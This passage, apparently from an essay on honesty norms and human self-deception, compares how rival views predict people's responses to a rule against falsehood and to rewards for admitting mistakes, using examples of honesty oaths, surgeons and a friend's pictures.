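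| Strategic | Little changes. | People become more accurate where a flattering belief no longer earns them anything. |
| Trade-off | People become less accurate when they badly need a flattering answer. | People become more accurate, because the true answer is safer to give. |
| Separate-processes | Little changes, unless the rule happens to make people check their evidence. | People check more evidence, but may still deceive themselves for comfort. |

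On all four views, the second norm should help, though for different reasons. If a school or company adopted it and its members became more self-aware, the result would be useful but wouldn't show which view is right. The views differ only on the first norm, so the ideal test would compare a group that follows only a rule against falsehood with another that is also rewarded for admitting mistakes.

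The oaths that researchers have tested resemble the first norm. They ask people to report truthfully something they already know, such as how many stars are on their cards or how much they earned. Nobody in these experiments first had to find out anything unwelcome about themselves, which is the step where self-deception would occur.

If the hospital praises surgeons for admitting error, an ambitious surgeon may start to confess to trivial mistakes, or come to believe in faults she doesn't have. The Munich contestants grew more confident when they stood to gain from it, and nothing obvious would stop people from becoming falsely modest if modesty were rewarded. The hospital would do better to reward her for accurately predicting what an independent reviewer will find in the recording.

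It also matters whether the speaker knows what the listener wants to hear. You know Errol hopes you like his pictures, so a promise of honesty gives you a reason to like them. If you had to explain your opinion to a stranger whose taste you didn't know, no opinion would be safer than another, so you might as well look at the pictures carefully. On the trade-off view, strict honesty should therefore do least harm with listeners who have not revealed what they think. Researchers running the ideal test could check this by telling some people that their listener hopes they did well and telling others nothing about the listener's hopes.
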